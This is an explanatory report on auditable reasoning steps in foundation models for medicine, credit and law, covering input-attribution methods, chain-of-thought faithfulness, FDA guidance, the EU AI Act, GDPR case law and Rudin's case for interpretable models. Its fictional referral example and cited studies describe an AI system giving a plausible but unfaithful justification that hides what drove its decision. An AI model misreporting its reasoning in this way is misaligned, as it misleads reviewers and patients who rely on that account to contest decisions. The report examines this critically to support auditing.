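# Explainable AI recommendations for foundation models in high-stakes domains: auditable steps, what they require and what they cost

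## What an auditable intermediate step is

An auditable intermediate step is a recorded stage between an AI system's input and its decision that another person can check and, if it is wrong, contest. Researchers, regulators and developers have drawn on explainable AI, which is research into helping people understand how AI systems arrive at their outputs, for recommendations about using large AI models in medicine, credit, law, hiring and driving. Many of them recommend that these systems record such steps. They disagree about what should count as a step, and some would rather see test results than reasons of any kind.

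Bommasani, Hudson and colleagues (2021) coined the term "foundation model" in *On the Opportunities and Risks of Foundation Models* for any model that is trained on broad data and can be adapted to a wide range of tasks. The training is mostly self-supervised, which means that the model learns from tasks such as predicting a missing word, and nobody needs to label the data by hand. The word "foundation" marks the model as unfinished, a base on which a hospital or a bank builds its own application. The best-known kind is the large language model, which produces text one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, based on all the text before it. Yang, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models*, list law, medicine and finance among the fields where these models have become essential tools.

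All three are high-stakes domains, fields in which a wrong decision can seriously harm a person's health, liberty, income or rights. People in these fields have long checked decisions, and foundation models make that harder. Nanda Kishore and Navaneethan (2026), in *From task-specific networks to foundation models in diabetes care*, divide medical AI into three eras and rate the auditability of each. They rate risk scores with fixed weights "full", since a doctor can redo the sum on paper. Neural networks that do one task, such as grading photographs of the retina, are rated "partial". Foundation models are rated "structurally limited", because of their scale and because outsiders do not know what went into their training data. The ratings are the judgement of two computer scientists, not a measurement.

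### A referral letter

Suppose that a hospital uses a language model to sort letters from family doctors. The system reads each letter and marks it urgent or routine for suspected cancer under a published guideline. One letter concerns a woman of 58 who has been hoarse for five weeks. She had a cold at the start, which cleared up within a week, and she used to smoke. The heading reads "Routine referral", because the software in the doctor's practice prints those words on every letter unless someone changes them. The guideline asks for an urgent appointment when a patient over 45 has been hoarse for more than three weeks and nothing else explains it. (Letter and guideline are both fictional, and a real guideline would be longer.)

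The letter meets the criterion, but the system marks it routine. A reviewer, the person who checks the system's output before or after it takes effect, sees only the letter and the word "routine". The system may have misread the five weeks, used an outdated guideline, treated the cold as an explanation for the hoarseness, or simply followed the heading. Each of these faults needs a different fix, and the reviewer can't tell from the label which one occurred.

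### Why scores for input features fall short

Most earlier explanation methods score how much each part of the input mattered. *Why Should I Trust You?* (Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, 2016) introduced LIME, which works on any classifier (a model that chooses among fixed labels) without access to its internals. LIME makes many copies of one input with random parts removed, records the classifier's prediction for each, and fits a simple weighted sum to those predictions, giving the most weight to the copies closest to the original. The fitted model g minimises L(f, g, πₓ) + Ω(g), where L measures how far g's predictions differ from those of the classifier f near the input x, πₓ defines what counts as near, and Ω penalises complexity. In the paper's example, a model predicts flu, and LIME shows the doctor that sneezing and headache counted for the prediction and the absence of fatigue counted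 against it. *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP, which also gives each feature an importance value for one prediction. SHAP uses the Shapley value from game theory, which divides a payoff among players by averaging what each adds to every possible coalition of the others.

SHAP and LIME can only explain a number, such as the probability of flu, and not a paragraph of text. *Multi-Level Explanations for Generative Language Models* (Monteiro Paes, Wei and colleagues, 2024) therefore adds a "scalarizer", a function that turns the output into a number, for instance by measuring how similar a new output is to the original one. Long inputs are also a problem, because the exact form of SHAP needs a number of model runs that grows exponentially with the number of input parts. A letter of thirty sentences has more than a billion possible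 subsets. LIME by default uses thousands of runs for each explanation. The 2024 method reduces the number of runs by scoring whole sentences first, and then scoring phrases or words only in the sentences that mattered. In tests on summarising and question answering, its explanations matched the model's behaviour around a given input better than the alternatives did, so the older methods can be adapted to text. However, according to *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025), nobody has yet given Shapley values a sound theoretical basis for open-ended text.

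A deeper difficulty is that each word a language model generates becomes part of its input for the next. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, gives the example of translating "The dog is black" into French as "Le chien est noir". If the model's own earlier words may receive credit for "noir", they receive most of it, since "Le chien est" helps to predict what comes next. If only the English sentence may receive credit, most of it goes to "black". Nguyen ran a related method, Integrated Gradients, on a model that answered 120 questions. The model's own generated tokens received 29% of the credit and the question 25%. An auditor who concluded from such a result that the question hardly mattered would commit what Nguyen calls the self-attribution fallacy. The percentages come from one small model and answers of at most 16 tokens, so they will not carry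 over to other systems, but the ambiguity about which words may receive credit will. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (2025) makes the related point that explaining each token separately and then combining the results fails to preserve how one token led to the next.

The hospital needs to know whether the system ever compared five weeks with the three-week limit. Even flawless scores would not show this, though they might show that "five weeks" and "Routine" both weighed heavily in the decision.

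### Faithful and plausible explanations

An explanation is faithful if it reflects what produced the answer, and plausible if it convinces a reader. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020) argued in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* that researchers often fail to distinguish the two and that this is dangerous.

An explanation of the referral decision can be plausible without being faithful. Suppose the system justifies marking the letter routine by saying that the patient's hoarseness followed a cold, which explains it, so the criterion for an urgent appointment is not met. A busy reviewer could well accept that, since it cites a fact from the letter and a condition from the guideline. But when someone at the hospital deletes the heading "Routine referral" and resubmits the letter, the system marks it urgent, although nothing about the patient has changed. The explanation left out the heading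 that had determined the decision, so it was unfaithful. An explanation can also be faithful but implausible. "Marked routine because the heading contains the word routine" would be absurd as a medical reason but far more useful to the hospital.

Jacovi and Goldberg describe a judge who sees a model's prediction that a defendant will reoffend and takes the accompanying explanation to be the model's real reasoning. They suggest that a plausible but unfaithful explanation may be the worst possible outcome in this case. They add that human ratings cannot show whether an explanation is faithful, because people who already understood the model would not need the explanation, and people who do not can only report whether it convinces them. Agarwal, Tanneru and Lakkaraju (2024), in *Faithfulness vs. Plausibility*, apply the distinction to language models that explain themselves. In their hypothetical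 example, a model predicts epilepsy and cites blood counts and serotonin levels, but the prediction actually depends on the number of days since the patient's last visit. They expect such explanations to be plausible by default, because developers train the models on human writing and then reward answers that human raters find coherent. This argument about incentives does not establish how often the explanations are wrong.

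Faithfulness is also a matter of degree. Any explanation shorter than the model loses something, so Jacovi and Goldberg call the strictly faithful explanation a "unicorn" and ask instead whether a method is faithful enough for a given task or range of inputs. *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) still uses their definitions and treats faithfulness as a matter of degree, but requires that a proper check be capable of refuting the explanation. Rerunning the model on the letter without its heading meets that requirement, unlike reading the explanation and finding it sensible.

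### From hidden mechanisms to written reasoning

The present debate about visible steps took shape in 2021 and 2022, and in that short time the word "step" acquired two meanings.

In their report's chapter on interpretability, Bommasani and colleagues were wary of post-hoc explanations, which a separate method or a further query produces after the decision. These explanations can mislead about the causes of a decision because they don't come from the process that made it. They saw a further problem specific to foundation models, because nobody knew whether such a model works as one machine with shared parts or as a loose collection of many. An explanation that holds for one task may therefore not apply to the next. They also doubted that training models to explain themselves would help much, given how easily these models produce fluent text with no grounding in truth.

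They hoped to explain the mechanisms inside the models. For example, GPT-3, a language model from 2020, could add small numbers. If researchers found the mechanism that did the adding, they could then check whether the model also used it as an intermediate step in solving a word problem. A step in this sense is a piece of internal computation, and seeing it takes access to the model and considerable skill. The chapter also acknowledged that the spread of foundation models conflicted with a plea by the computer scientist Cynthia Rudin and others to keep black boxes out of high-stakes decisions. Elsewhere the report called for much more rigorous testing and auditing of deployed models that affect people's lives.

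A few months later, Wei, Wang and colleagues (2022) tested models on word problems in *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models*. In one problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. Asked for the answer alone, the model gave 27. When the prompt contained a worked example with the reasoning written out, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, then correctly answered 9. The text before the answer is the chain of thought. Wei and colleagues valued it mainly because it raised accuracy, but they also described it as "an interpretable window into the behavior of the model" that offers a chance to find where the reasoning went wrong. In the same sentence, they cautioned that how to fully characterise the computations behind an answer remained an open question.

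"Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models" reports tests that bear on how far a model's written reasoning can be trusted. When the model gave its answer before its reasoning, accuracy fell to roughly the level without any reasoning, so the reasoning helped only when it came first. Replacing the reasoning with a row of dots did no better, which suggests that the content of the steps mattered and not just the extra computation. In 48 of 50 chains of thought that led to correct answers on school mathematics problems, the logic and arithmetic were sound. In the other two, the model reached the right number by coincidence. Of 50 chains that led to wrong answers, a little under half were nearly right, and the rest contained serious errors of understanding or coherence.

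These results show that the written steps helped the model and that most of those behind correct answers made sense as arithmetic. They do not show that each sentence corresponded to what the model computed. Arithmetic is also easier to audit than many tasks, because a reader can check every line without knowing anything about the model. A reader may not be able to check a referral decision this way. The survey *Explainable artificial intelligence (XAI)* (2025) presents chain of thought as an effective way to understand a model's rationale but, on the same page, reports evidence that it can miss the true one. In the 2022 experiments, the technique needed worked examples in the prompt and helped only models of around 100 billion parameters or more. Developers have since released models that reason at length by default, such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1. People still describe the written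 reasoning as a window into the model and call each sentence a step.

### Who the audit is for

Whether a step is auditable depends on who has to audit it. Ribeiro and colleagues noted that a specialist may be able to read a small network of probabilities, but a lay reader would do better with a short list of weighted features. Four audiences have a legitimate interest in the referral decision.

Developers want to find the fault and repair it. They can look inside the model, alter letters and run them through it again, and they can accept long, technical and ugly explanations as long as the explanations are faithful.

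The deciding professional, here the specialist or nurse who acts on the mark, has perhaps a minute for each letter. To decide whether to overrule the system, they need to see which facts it took from the letter and which criterion it applied. A plausible but unfaithful explanation does the most immediate damage at this stage, because it removes their reason to look again.

The affected person is the patient, who cannot open the model and has no other letters to compare with her own. She needs a reason in plain words that is specific enough to dispute. For example, if someone tells her that a cold explained her hoarseness, she can answer that the cold was over four weeks ago. A statement that the system weighed all relevant factors gives her nothing specific to dispute.

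The regulator looks at thousands of decisions over several years, often long after the event. For that purpose records have to be complete, comparable between hospitals and safe from later editing. (What the law entitles each of these parties to receive is a separate matter.)

An explanation that serves one audience can be useless to another. A diagram of a model's internal mechanisms, for example, might fully satisfy the developer but be worthless to the patient. Bommasani and colleagues warned that methods that assume access to a model's parameters keep knowledge of the model with its owners, and urged researchers to ask whether they were making models interpretable to owners or to everyone.

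### Between the letter and the decision

An auditor who wanted to know why the hoarse patient got a routine appointment would ask for the following:

- the letter exactly as the system received it, with the heading and any errors from scanning
- the version of the guideline in force that day, and the passage that the system applied
- the facts that the system took from the letter, each tied to the sentence it came from (age 58, hoarse for five weeks, cold gone after one)
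- the result for each criterion: over 45, yes; more than three weeks, yes; no other explanation, wrongly no
- anything outside the criteria that changed the result, such as the heading
- the version of the model, its instructions and its settings, so that someone can run the letter again
- the name of anyone who confirmed or changed the mark, and when

Ordinary software can easily log the letter, the guideline, the model version and the reviewer's name. The facts and the verdict on each criterion exist in readable form only if the hospital has built the system to produce them, and even then the system may not have used what it wrote. The heading's influence may not appear in any record. It might be detectable only by examining the model's computation, or by changing the heading and checking whether the result changes.

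Proposals for explainable AI in high-stakes domains differ mostly in which of these items they rely on. Advocates of models that are interpretable by design want the steps a person reads to be the same steps that compute the output. Others would read the model's chain of thought, which is imperfect but available and often informative. A third group trusts the constructive trace, which is a record of the searches, calculations and tool calls the system carried out, not a narrative about them. Some would set reasons aside and measure how often the system gets letters right when the true outcome is known.

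Two disputes recur throughout this topic. The first is whether written steps show what produced the answer. In *How does Chain of Thought Think?*, Chen, Plaat and van Stein (2025) call this unresolved. The second is how much auditable steps reduce performance, both when a system has to show them in daily use and when developers have to train and design models to keep them readable.

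## What laws and regulators require

The main American and European rules on AI in medicine and credit require information about inputs, criteria, testing and the system's part in a decision. The recipient may be a doctor, a rejected customer or a bank supervisor. None of these rules creates a general duty to disclose the model's internal computation, so the common claim that the law already entitles people to the model's reasoning overstates them. However, the European Union's highest court has ruled that an explanation must describe what the system actually did, which is hard to establish for a language model.

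### Software that advises doctors

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) regulates medical devices in the United States, and software can count as a device. In the 21st Century Cures Act, Congress exempted some software that advises health professionals. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026) sets out how the agency interprets that exemption. The guidance is not binding, and developers may meet the statute in other ways. Software is exempt only if it meets four criteria:

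1. It does not acquire, process or analyse medical images, signals from laboratory test devices, or patterns such as the repeated readings of a glucose monitor.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's symptoms and test results or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or provides recommendations to a health care professional, without being meant to replace or direct that person's judgement.
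4. It enables the professional to review the basis for a recommendation independently, so that they do not rely primarily on the software.

Software that fails any of these conditions is a device and comes under FDA oversight. Its developer may still be able to sell it, but must meet the rules for devices. American law therefore makes an explanation a condition of the exemption, not a requirement for all medical AI. The exemption covers only advice to professionals, so software that advises patients or their carers is a device, however well it explains its advice.

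For the fourth criterion, the FDA recommends that the software or its labelling state the intended use, users and patients. It should also state what medical information the software needs, how to obtain it and the quality required. A plain-language description should cover the general method (such as a meta-analysis, an expert panel or machine learning), the data behind it and the results of clinical validation, so that doctors can judge whether the evidence fits their own patients. For each patient, the output should give the relevant facts and flag missing, corrupted or unexpected values. The FDA adds that professionals benefit from seeing how the logic applied to the patient, for instance how the patient's data matched a guideline's criteria. It makes no exception for complex or proprietary software.

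Two of the FDA's examples show the difference between a program that passes and one that fails. The first lists treatment options for end-stage kidney disease by following practice guidelines. It passes because it names the guidelines, describes how the patient's details match their criteria and reports any expected data missing from the record. The second suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its developers trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinical sites, and doctors have time to consider its result. But it fails because they cannot tell which information it took from the patient's record or the radiologist's report, whether the development and validation data were independent, or which key variables influenced the recommendation.

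That last requirement concerns which inputs mattered, and it is the closest the guidance comes to addressing how a model works internally. For a simple classifier, a scoring method such as SHAP could in principle identify those inputs. The FDA does not prescribe a way to find the key variables in a language model, or a test of whether the displayed basis is what produced the recommendation. A program that reached its answer some other way and printed a suitable guideline passage beside it might therefore look compliant.

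Urgency can rule out the exemption. In the FDA's view, software for a critical, time-sensitive decision cannot meet the fourth criterion, because the professional is unlikely to have time to review the basis for its recommendation. Haste also increases automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on an automated suggestion. The FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules against software that predicts future cardiovascular events from a patient's weight, smoking status, blood pressure and a blood test, but it does intend to enforce them if the same software predicts an event in the next 24 hours. A program that uses a radiologist's findings to indicate whether a stroke patient should go to a major stroke centre is also a device because the decision is urgent, and better explanations would not exempt it.

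The referral system described earlier would be a borderline case. Its only output is "urgent" or "routine", and software that gives a single directive normally fails the third criterion. But the FDA does not intend to enforce the device rules where only one option is clinically appropriate and the software meets every other requirement. In one of its examples, software assigns patients with chronic low back pain to a single pathway, such as conservative treatment or referral to a spinal surgeon, and a professional reviews the recommendation. Similar software for acute back pain after an injury remains a device. An American hospital could argue that five weeks of hoarseness resembles the chronic case. The fourth criterion would be harder to meet, because the FDA assumes in its examples that the professional has enough time and training to study the basis for a recommendation. The hospital's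 reviewer has about a minute and is given no basis.

### The European AI Act

The EU's AI Act, Regulation (EU) 2024/1689, places duties on providers, which develop AI systems and put them on the market, and on deployers, which use them. Four articles concern explanations from systems the Act classes as high-risk.

Article 12 requires that these systems automatically record events over their lifetime, so that people can identify risks and monitor how the systems operate. The hospital's log would show that the system processed the letter on a certain day, but Article 12 does not require the log to include the reasons for the mark.

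Article 13 requires the provider to make the system transparent enough for deployers to interpret its output and use it appropriately. The provider must also supply instructions covering matters such as the system's purpose, accuracy and foreseeable risks. Where applicable, the instructions must describe the system's capacity to provide information that helps explain its output. The words "where applicable" allow for a system with little or no such capacity, but its deployers must still be able to interpret its output.

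Under Article 14, the people who oversee the system need to understand its capacities and limits, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the output correctly, and be able to override or stop the system. The article mentions interpretation tools as one aid but does not require any particular tool.

Article 86 gives people the right to an explanation from the deployer when a decision has legal or similarly significant effects on them and they consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. The explanation must be clear and meaningful, and cover the AI system's role in the procedure and the main elements of the decision. A bank could meet this duty without access to the internals of a model it rents from another company.

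Most of these duties do not apply yet. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed them six days before they were due to start on 2 August 2026. Lawmakers said that delays in technical standards and in setting up national enforcement bodies had made compliance more burdensome than expected. According to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, by the law firm Cuatrecasas, systems in the fields listed in Annex III of the Act now have until 2 December 2027, and systems embedded in products already covered by EU safety law have until 2 August 2028. According to the National Law Review, the earlier date covers AI for credit assessment, employment and law enforcement, and the later date covers medical devices.

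The date when Article 86 takes effect is less clear. Another law firm, White & Case, in *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*, describes the delay as covering most of the high-risk duties in Chapter III. Articles 12, 13 and 14 are in that chapter, but Article 86 is in Chapter IX. A rejected applicant's lawyer could therefore argue that the right to an explanation already applies, though the bank's lawyer could answer that it has no practical effect until the rules on what counts as high-risk take effect.

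Who can demand an explanation also depends on why a system counts as high-risk. Article 86 covers only systems listed in Annex III, which include those for credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients. An outpatient referral is probably not an emergency in this sense. The hospital's system would more likely be high-risk as a medical device, and the hoarse patient would then have no right under Article 86. This could still change, because the European Commission has issued draft guidelines on classifying such systems, as the law firm Paul, Weiss notes in *Next stop on the digital omnibus*.

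Product law may also displace some of the provider's duties. A new Article 2(13) in the amended text, available in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), allows the EU to limit specific requirements in Articles 9 to 15 for regulated products where the law on those products protects people at least as well. The Commission has until 2 August 2027 to specify which systems and requirements this covers. Until it does, a maker of medical software cannot know exactly which transparency and logging duties will apply in 2028.

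Most hospitals and their software vendors buy access to foundation models rather than train them, and often know little about them. The amended Article 25(4) therefore requires the supplier of a model and the provider of the high-risk system to agree in writing on the information, technical access and other help that the provider needs to comply. Suppliers of free, open-source components are exempt, unless the component is a general-purpose AI model. The article ties this help to the generally acknowledged state of the art, so a supplier could argue that it need not deliver a faithful account of the model's computation when no accepted method exists for producing one.

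### A refused phone contract

The AI Act's delay leaves in place an older right under the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR). Article 22 restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on a person. In many cases, it also gives that person the right to obtain human intervention, express a point of view and contest the decision. Article 15(1)(h) entitles them to "meaningful information about the logic involved". The Court of Justice of the European Union interpreted that phrase in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), case C-203/22.

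An Austrian mobile phone operator refused a €10-a-month contract to a woman the judgment calls CK, because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her as not creditworthy enough. CK complained to the data protection authority, which ordered the agency to explain the logic of the assessment. The agency went to court, claiming that a trade secret excused it from telling her anything more.

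In October 2019 Austria's Federal Administrative Court found that the agency had infringed the GDPR. The agency had sent CK a score and told her that certain socio-demographic data had received "equal weighting", which did not enable her to understand how the score was produced. CK then asked the City of Vienna to enforce the ruling. The city refused, saying the agency had done enough, although the agency had sent her nothing new since the ruling.

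CK sued again, and the Administrative Court in Vienna appointed an expert to work out what the agency had to tell her. The expert thought she needed at least the personal data that went into each factor, the mathematical formula, her value for each factor, and the intervals within which different data receive the same value. The expert also thought the agency should give her a list of the scores it had calculated under the same rule in the six months before and after her own, so that she could check this information.

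The Vienna court had also noticed that the information CK received showed she had very good credit, while the profile behind the refusal had rated her unable to afford €10 a month. The explanation appeared to describe a different calculation from the one that had decided her case. In the terms introduced earlier, it was plausible, at least to the city's officials, but there were clear signs that it was not faithful.

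The Court of Justice ruled on 27 February 2025 that people in CK's position have a "genuine right to an explanation" of how the automated mechanism worked and of its result. The explanation must describe "the procedure and principles actually applied" to their data concisely and intelligibly, so that they can understand which of their personal data the system used and contest the decision. A company must provide this explanation even when the processing is complex.

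The Court also said that a company cannot meet its duty merely by sending a complex formula or describing every step of the automated process, because neither is concise and intelligible enough. It cited official guidelines under which a company does not necessarily have to disclose the full algorithm. For profiling like CK's, it suggested that the Vienna court might accept a statement of how much a change in her data would have changed the result. This is a counterfactual explanation, which a company can produce by changing the inputs and running the system again, without examining the model's internals.

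The judges were stricter about the mismatch that the Vienna court had found. If a calculation other than the one described to CK had led to the refusal, the agency had to explain the procedure behind the real result. CK could also demand an explanation of how the "equal weighting" score differed from that result.

The Vienna expert wanted the formula, but the Court did not adopt the expert's list as the standard and ruled that sending a complex formula would not be enough. Some lawyers have taken the judgment to require more than it does. The law firm Taylor Wessing's *ECJ on scoring* (2025), for example, summarises it as a duty to provide "detailed information on the data and formulas".

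A regulator or judge may see more than the customer. If a company believes an explanation would reveal trade secrets or other people's data, it must give the protected information to the data protection authority or the court, which decides how much the customer may see. The judges found that EU law does not permit Austria's general rule against access where a trade secret is at stake. Data protection authorities can also demand all the information they need for their tasks, which could include details of a model's internal workings if the authority could use them.

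A decision can still fall under these rules even if a human signs it. *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, by the law firm Arthur Cox, cites an earlier judgment about the German credit agency SCHUFA, in which the Court held that calculating a credit score is itself an automated decision if a third party "draws strongly" on the score when deciding whether to make a contract. By analogy, a hospital whose nurses nearly always confirm the system's mark might be making automated decisions too. If so, Article 22 would allow those based on health data only with explicit consent or for reasons of substantial public interest, and with suitable safeguards.

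The "actually applied" requirement will be harder to meet for a language model than for a credit score. The credit agency could look up the scoring rule its staff had written. The hospital can look up the guideline it gave the model, but not whether the model followed it. A counterfactual, such as rerunning the model on the letter without its heading, is a promising way around this problem. However, the Court proposed that approach for profiling from personal data and has not yet ruled on whether it suffices for a model that reads free text.

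### Banks and their supervisors

Bank supervisors also care about explanations, because a bank that misunderstands its own model can lose money or hold too little capital. *Managing explanations* (Pérez-Cruz, Prenio and colleagues, 2025) examines how supervisors' rules on managing such risks apply to AI, reviewing guidelines from Canada, Japan, the United Arab Emirates, the United Kingdom and the United States. The paper was written for the Financial Stability Institute, part of the Bank for International Settlements (BIS), but does not necessarily represent the BIS's views.

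Few of these guidelines mention explainability, but most imply it. Many call for directors and senior managers to understand a model well enough to challenge it. Developers must document its theory, assumptions, logic and limitations, and independent validators must check that it is conceptually sound. Canada's coming model-risk guideline, E-23, is more explicit. In the 2023 draft that Pérez-Cruz and colleagues reviewed, the supervisor expects validators to ensure that relevant stakeholders can understand the model.

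Banks that buy their models from other companies struggle with such requirements. In a 2024 survey by the Bank of England and the Financial Conduct Authority, cited by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues, half of the firms only partly understood the AI technologies they used because these came from third parties. Supervisors have responded differently. Under the UAE's guidelines, a third-party model that the bank does not fully understand is unfit for purpose. American guidance allows banks to rely more on benchmarks and on tests of how outputs respond to changed inputs, and Japanese guidance allows validation based on the best available information.

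Pérez-Cruz and colleagues argue that if supervisors strictly required an explanation of how a model reached each result, they could exclude deep neural networks and large language models altogether. The guidelines also call for closer scrutiny of riskier models, and opacity itself raises a model's risk rating, so explainability matters most for the models that lack it. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues also argue that excluding complex models could prevent banks from improving how they manage risk and serve customers.

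Their proposal has two stages. Supervisors would first ask a bank to justify a complex model by comparing it with simpler ones in a variety of scenarios. They could then permit a model that falls somewhat short of the explainability standard if its performance is "unambiguously and significantly better". In return, the bank would have to accept safeguards:

- frequent tests of whether the model gives stable and repeatable results, some of them by third parties
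- continuous monitoring of its outputs
- stronger data governance, risk management and human oversight
- automatic "circuit breakers" that halt the model in extreme or unexpected situations
- readiness to stop using the model quickly if its performance proves flawed, where the consequences could be serious

The paper suggests tighter limits on using complex models to calculate the capital a bank must hold. Supervisors might allow these models only for certain kinds of risk, or set a stricter minimum on the risk weights the models produce.

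The proposal depends on opaque models performing much better, but Pérez-Cruz and colleagues acknowledge that the Canadian supervisor and the Global Risk Institute think they may not. The proposal also cannot settle what a bank owes its customers. A supervisor can relax its own standards, but it cannot waive customers' rights under the GDPR, and the Court of Justice has rejected complexity as an excuse. In the United States, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act has long required lenders to give rejected applicants specific reasons. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues recognise that customers need simple explanations and suggest counterfactuals, such as telling an applicant that 15% less debt would have secured the mortgage. A bank could thus satisfy its supervisor with tests and its customers with counterfactuals, even if the model stayed opaque.

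### Whether a chain of thought would comply

If the law required the model's reasoning, a company with a reasoning model could try to comply by showing its chain of thought. Under the FDA's guidance, the text might help a doctor see how a patient's details matched a guideline. It would not replace the description of the data and validation studies, and a long transcript could cause the information overload that the FDA wants developers to avoid.

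A rejected customer in Europe would have stronger objections. Pages of reasoning would resemble the detailed account of every step that the Court of Justice found inadequate. A shorter version might be intelligible, but it would still fail if it did not describe the procedure the system actually applied. Pérez-Cruz and colleagues warn that reasoning models' explanations may resemble human reasoning without reflecting how the models reach their conclusions. A bank that relied on these explanations without further checks could repeat the agency's mistake and explain the wrong calculation.

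The bank or hospital must give the reasons for a decision because it made the decision or adopted the result. It can establish those reasons from criteria, records and tests. The common claim confuses them with the model's reasoning. Because the reasons must be true, the European rule gives the bank or hospital a practical interest in what happens inside the model, even though it doesn't have to show anyone the computation.

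### A compliant file on the referral letter

A vendor that sold the referral system in both the United States and the EU could prepare one file with these rules in mind. Some of the documents would describe the system as a whole:

- its purpose, the guideline it applies, the staff who may use it and the patients it covers, with a warning against use in emergencies
- the inputs that it reads, including the heading of each letter, and the quality of scan that it needs
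- a plain description of the method, the data behind it and the validation results, including any groups of patients for whom the vendor has not tested it
- the agreement with the company that supplies the foundation model, covering the information and technical access that the vendor needs
- instructions for the people who oversee the system, with its known limitations and the way to override it

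The rest would concern the hoarse patient: an automatic log of the run (a later section covers its design), a display that compares the facts from her letter with the guideline and flags anything missing, the reviewer's decision, and an explanation she can dispute.

The file would not need to include the model's parameters, a diagram of its internal computation or a transcript of its reasoning. But a complete file could still give the patient a false explanation if the hospital copied the system's own justification about her cold. An accurate explanation would be something like, "The system marked your letter as routine because of a standard heading that your doctor's software adds. Without that heading, it marks the same letter as urgent." The hospital could write that only after rerunning the letter without the heading.

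## The case for models that are interpretable by design

Rudin (2018), in *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions*, argues that developers should build models that are interpretable by design for high-stakes decisions. The output of such a model is computed through readable steps, so nobody has to reconstruct the reasons afterwards. Her case is strong when the input is a table of facts, such as a defendant's age and previous arrests. It is weaker for text and images, because the facts have to be extracted first, usually by an opaque neural network. Researchers have therefore built hybrids, in which an opaque part extracts named facts and a readable part computes the decision from them.

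### Rudin's argument

Rudin's first premise is that a post-hoc explanation of an opaque model must be wrong somewhere. She uses "explanation" to mean a second, simpler model that imitates the first. A perfect imitation could replace the original, and any other imitation misdescribes the original on some inputs. If an explanation is right 90% of the time, the reader usually can't tell which 10% of cases it gets wrong.

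A model built to imitate another may match its predictions almost exactly and still rely on different information. American courts use a commercial score called COMPAS to estimate whether a defendant will be arrested again. The news organisation ProPublica built a linear model of the scores that included race, and accused COMPAS of depending on race. Rudin replies that age and criminal history correlate with race, so race could help to reproduce the scores even if COMPAS never used it. An explanation can also leave out too much to be useful. Rudin shows two nearly identical heatmaps of the parts of a dog photograph that influenced an image classifier, one for the label "Siberian husky" and one for "transverse flute".

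The first premise holds for explanations that imitate the model, but some post-hoc explanations don't. Rerunning the letter without its heading shows what the model did on two inputs, without approximating it. Rudin also rejects such counterfactuals, partly because the smallest change that would reverse a decision may differ from person to person. That makes them less useful as general advice, but not false. She also concedes that post-hoc methods can catch gross faults. One research team noticed that its neural network was relying on the word "portable" on x-rays, which described the equipment rather than the patient, much as the hospital's system relied on a printed heading. In her view, an interpretable model "or even an explainable model" would have exposed this.

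Her second premise is that readable models are often just as accurate on structured data, meaning tables whose columns have a clear meaning. COMPAS uses more than 130 factors. An algorithm called CORELS produced a model with three rules, which predicts an arrest within two years if any of these is true:

- the person is male and aged 18 to 20
- the person is aged 21 to 23 and has two or three previous offences
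- the person has more than three previous offences

On data from Broward County in Florida, the short model and the model with a 130-entry form had similar rates of correct and incorrect predictions. The short model is also easier to apply correctly. If clerks mistype 1% of entries and the mistakes are independent, about 73% of 130-entry forms will contain at least one mistake.

CORELS searches for the list of rules that minimises the share of misclassified training cases plus λ times the number of rules. With λ at 0.01, it keeps a rule only if the rule reduces the error by at least one percentage point. Finding the best list is computationally hard, but CORELS found it for the Broward County data in under a minute.

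Rudin gives two further examples. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO held a competition in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted defaults and then explain it. Interpretable models did as well as black boxes on the same data. In her own work on electrical failures in New York, the algorithms' performance differed by at most 1%. Being able to read the models helped her team find errors in the data, and correcting them improved the predictions more than changing the algorithm did.

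Based on these premises, she suggests a rule that nobody may deploy a black box for certain high-stakes decisions if an interpretable model performs equally well. Her weaker alternative would require organisations that introduce a black box to report how accurate interpretable methods are on the same task. This is close to the proposal by Pérez-Cruz and colleagues that banks should justify complex models against simpler ones.

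### Why many good models suggest a simple one

Examples from justice and credit do not show that a readable model will exist for the next problem. Rudin's more general argument starts from what the statistician Leo Breiman called the Rashomon effect, which is that many different models often fit the same data about equally well. The Rashomon set contains every model f in a class F for which L(f) ≤ L(f*) + ε, where L is the error, f* is the best model in the class and ε is the extra error allowed. The Rashomon ratio is the share of models in the class that belong to this set.

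If a large and varied set of models all predict about equally well, the set probably includes one that people can read. Suppose a wavy curve predicts well, and every curve within a certain distance of it predicts nearly as well. If that distance is large enough, one of those curves will be smoother and have fewer terms. A simple and accurate model is still not guaranteed. *On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) proves that one exists under certain assumptions, including that simple models can closely approximate the complex ones.

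In *A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise*, Semenova, Chen and colleagues (2023) explain why Rashomon ratios are often large for tabular data on criminal justice, health care and lending. Outcomes in these fields are noisy, so two people with identical records can have different outcomes. Complex models fit the noise in the training data and do worse on new cases. Analysts therefore choose from a simpler class of models, where a larger share performs about equally well.

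Before searching for a simple model, an analyst can estimate whether one is likely to exist. *Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) recommends running several different kinds of algorithm on the data. If they all perform similarly, the Rashomon set is probably large, which makes it more likely to include a simple model. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, gives an example from Bruce Hoadley, who designed credit scores at Fair Isaac (now FICO). His models with 27 to 36 characteristics all performed the same on test data, and his readable scorecard slightly outperformed a neural network with 2,000 connection weights. Breiman dismissed the case as an exception.

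### Letters and photographs

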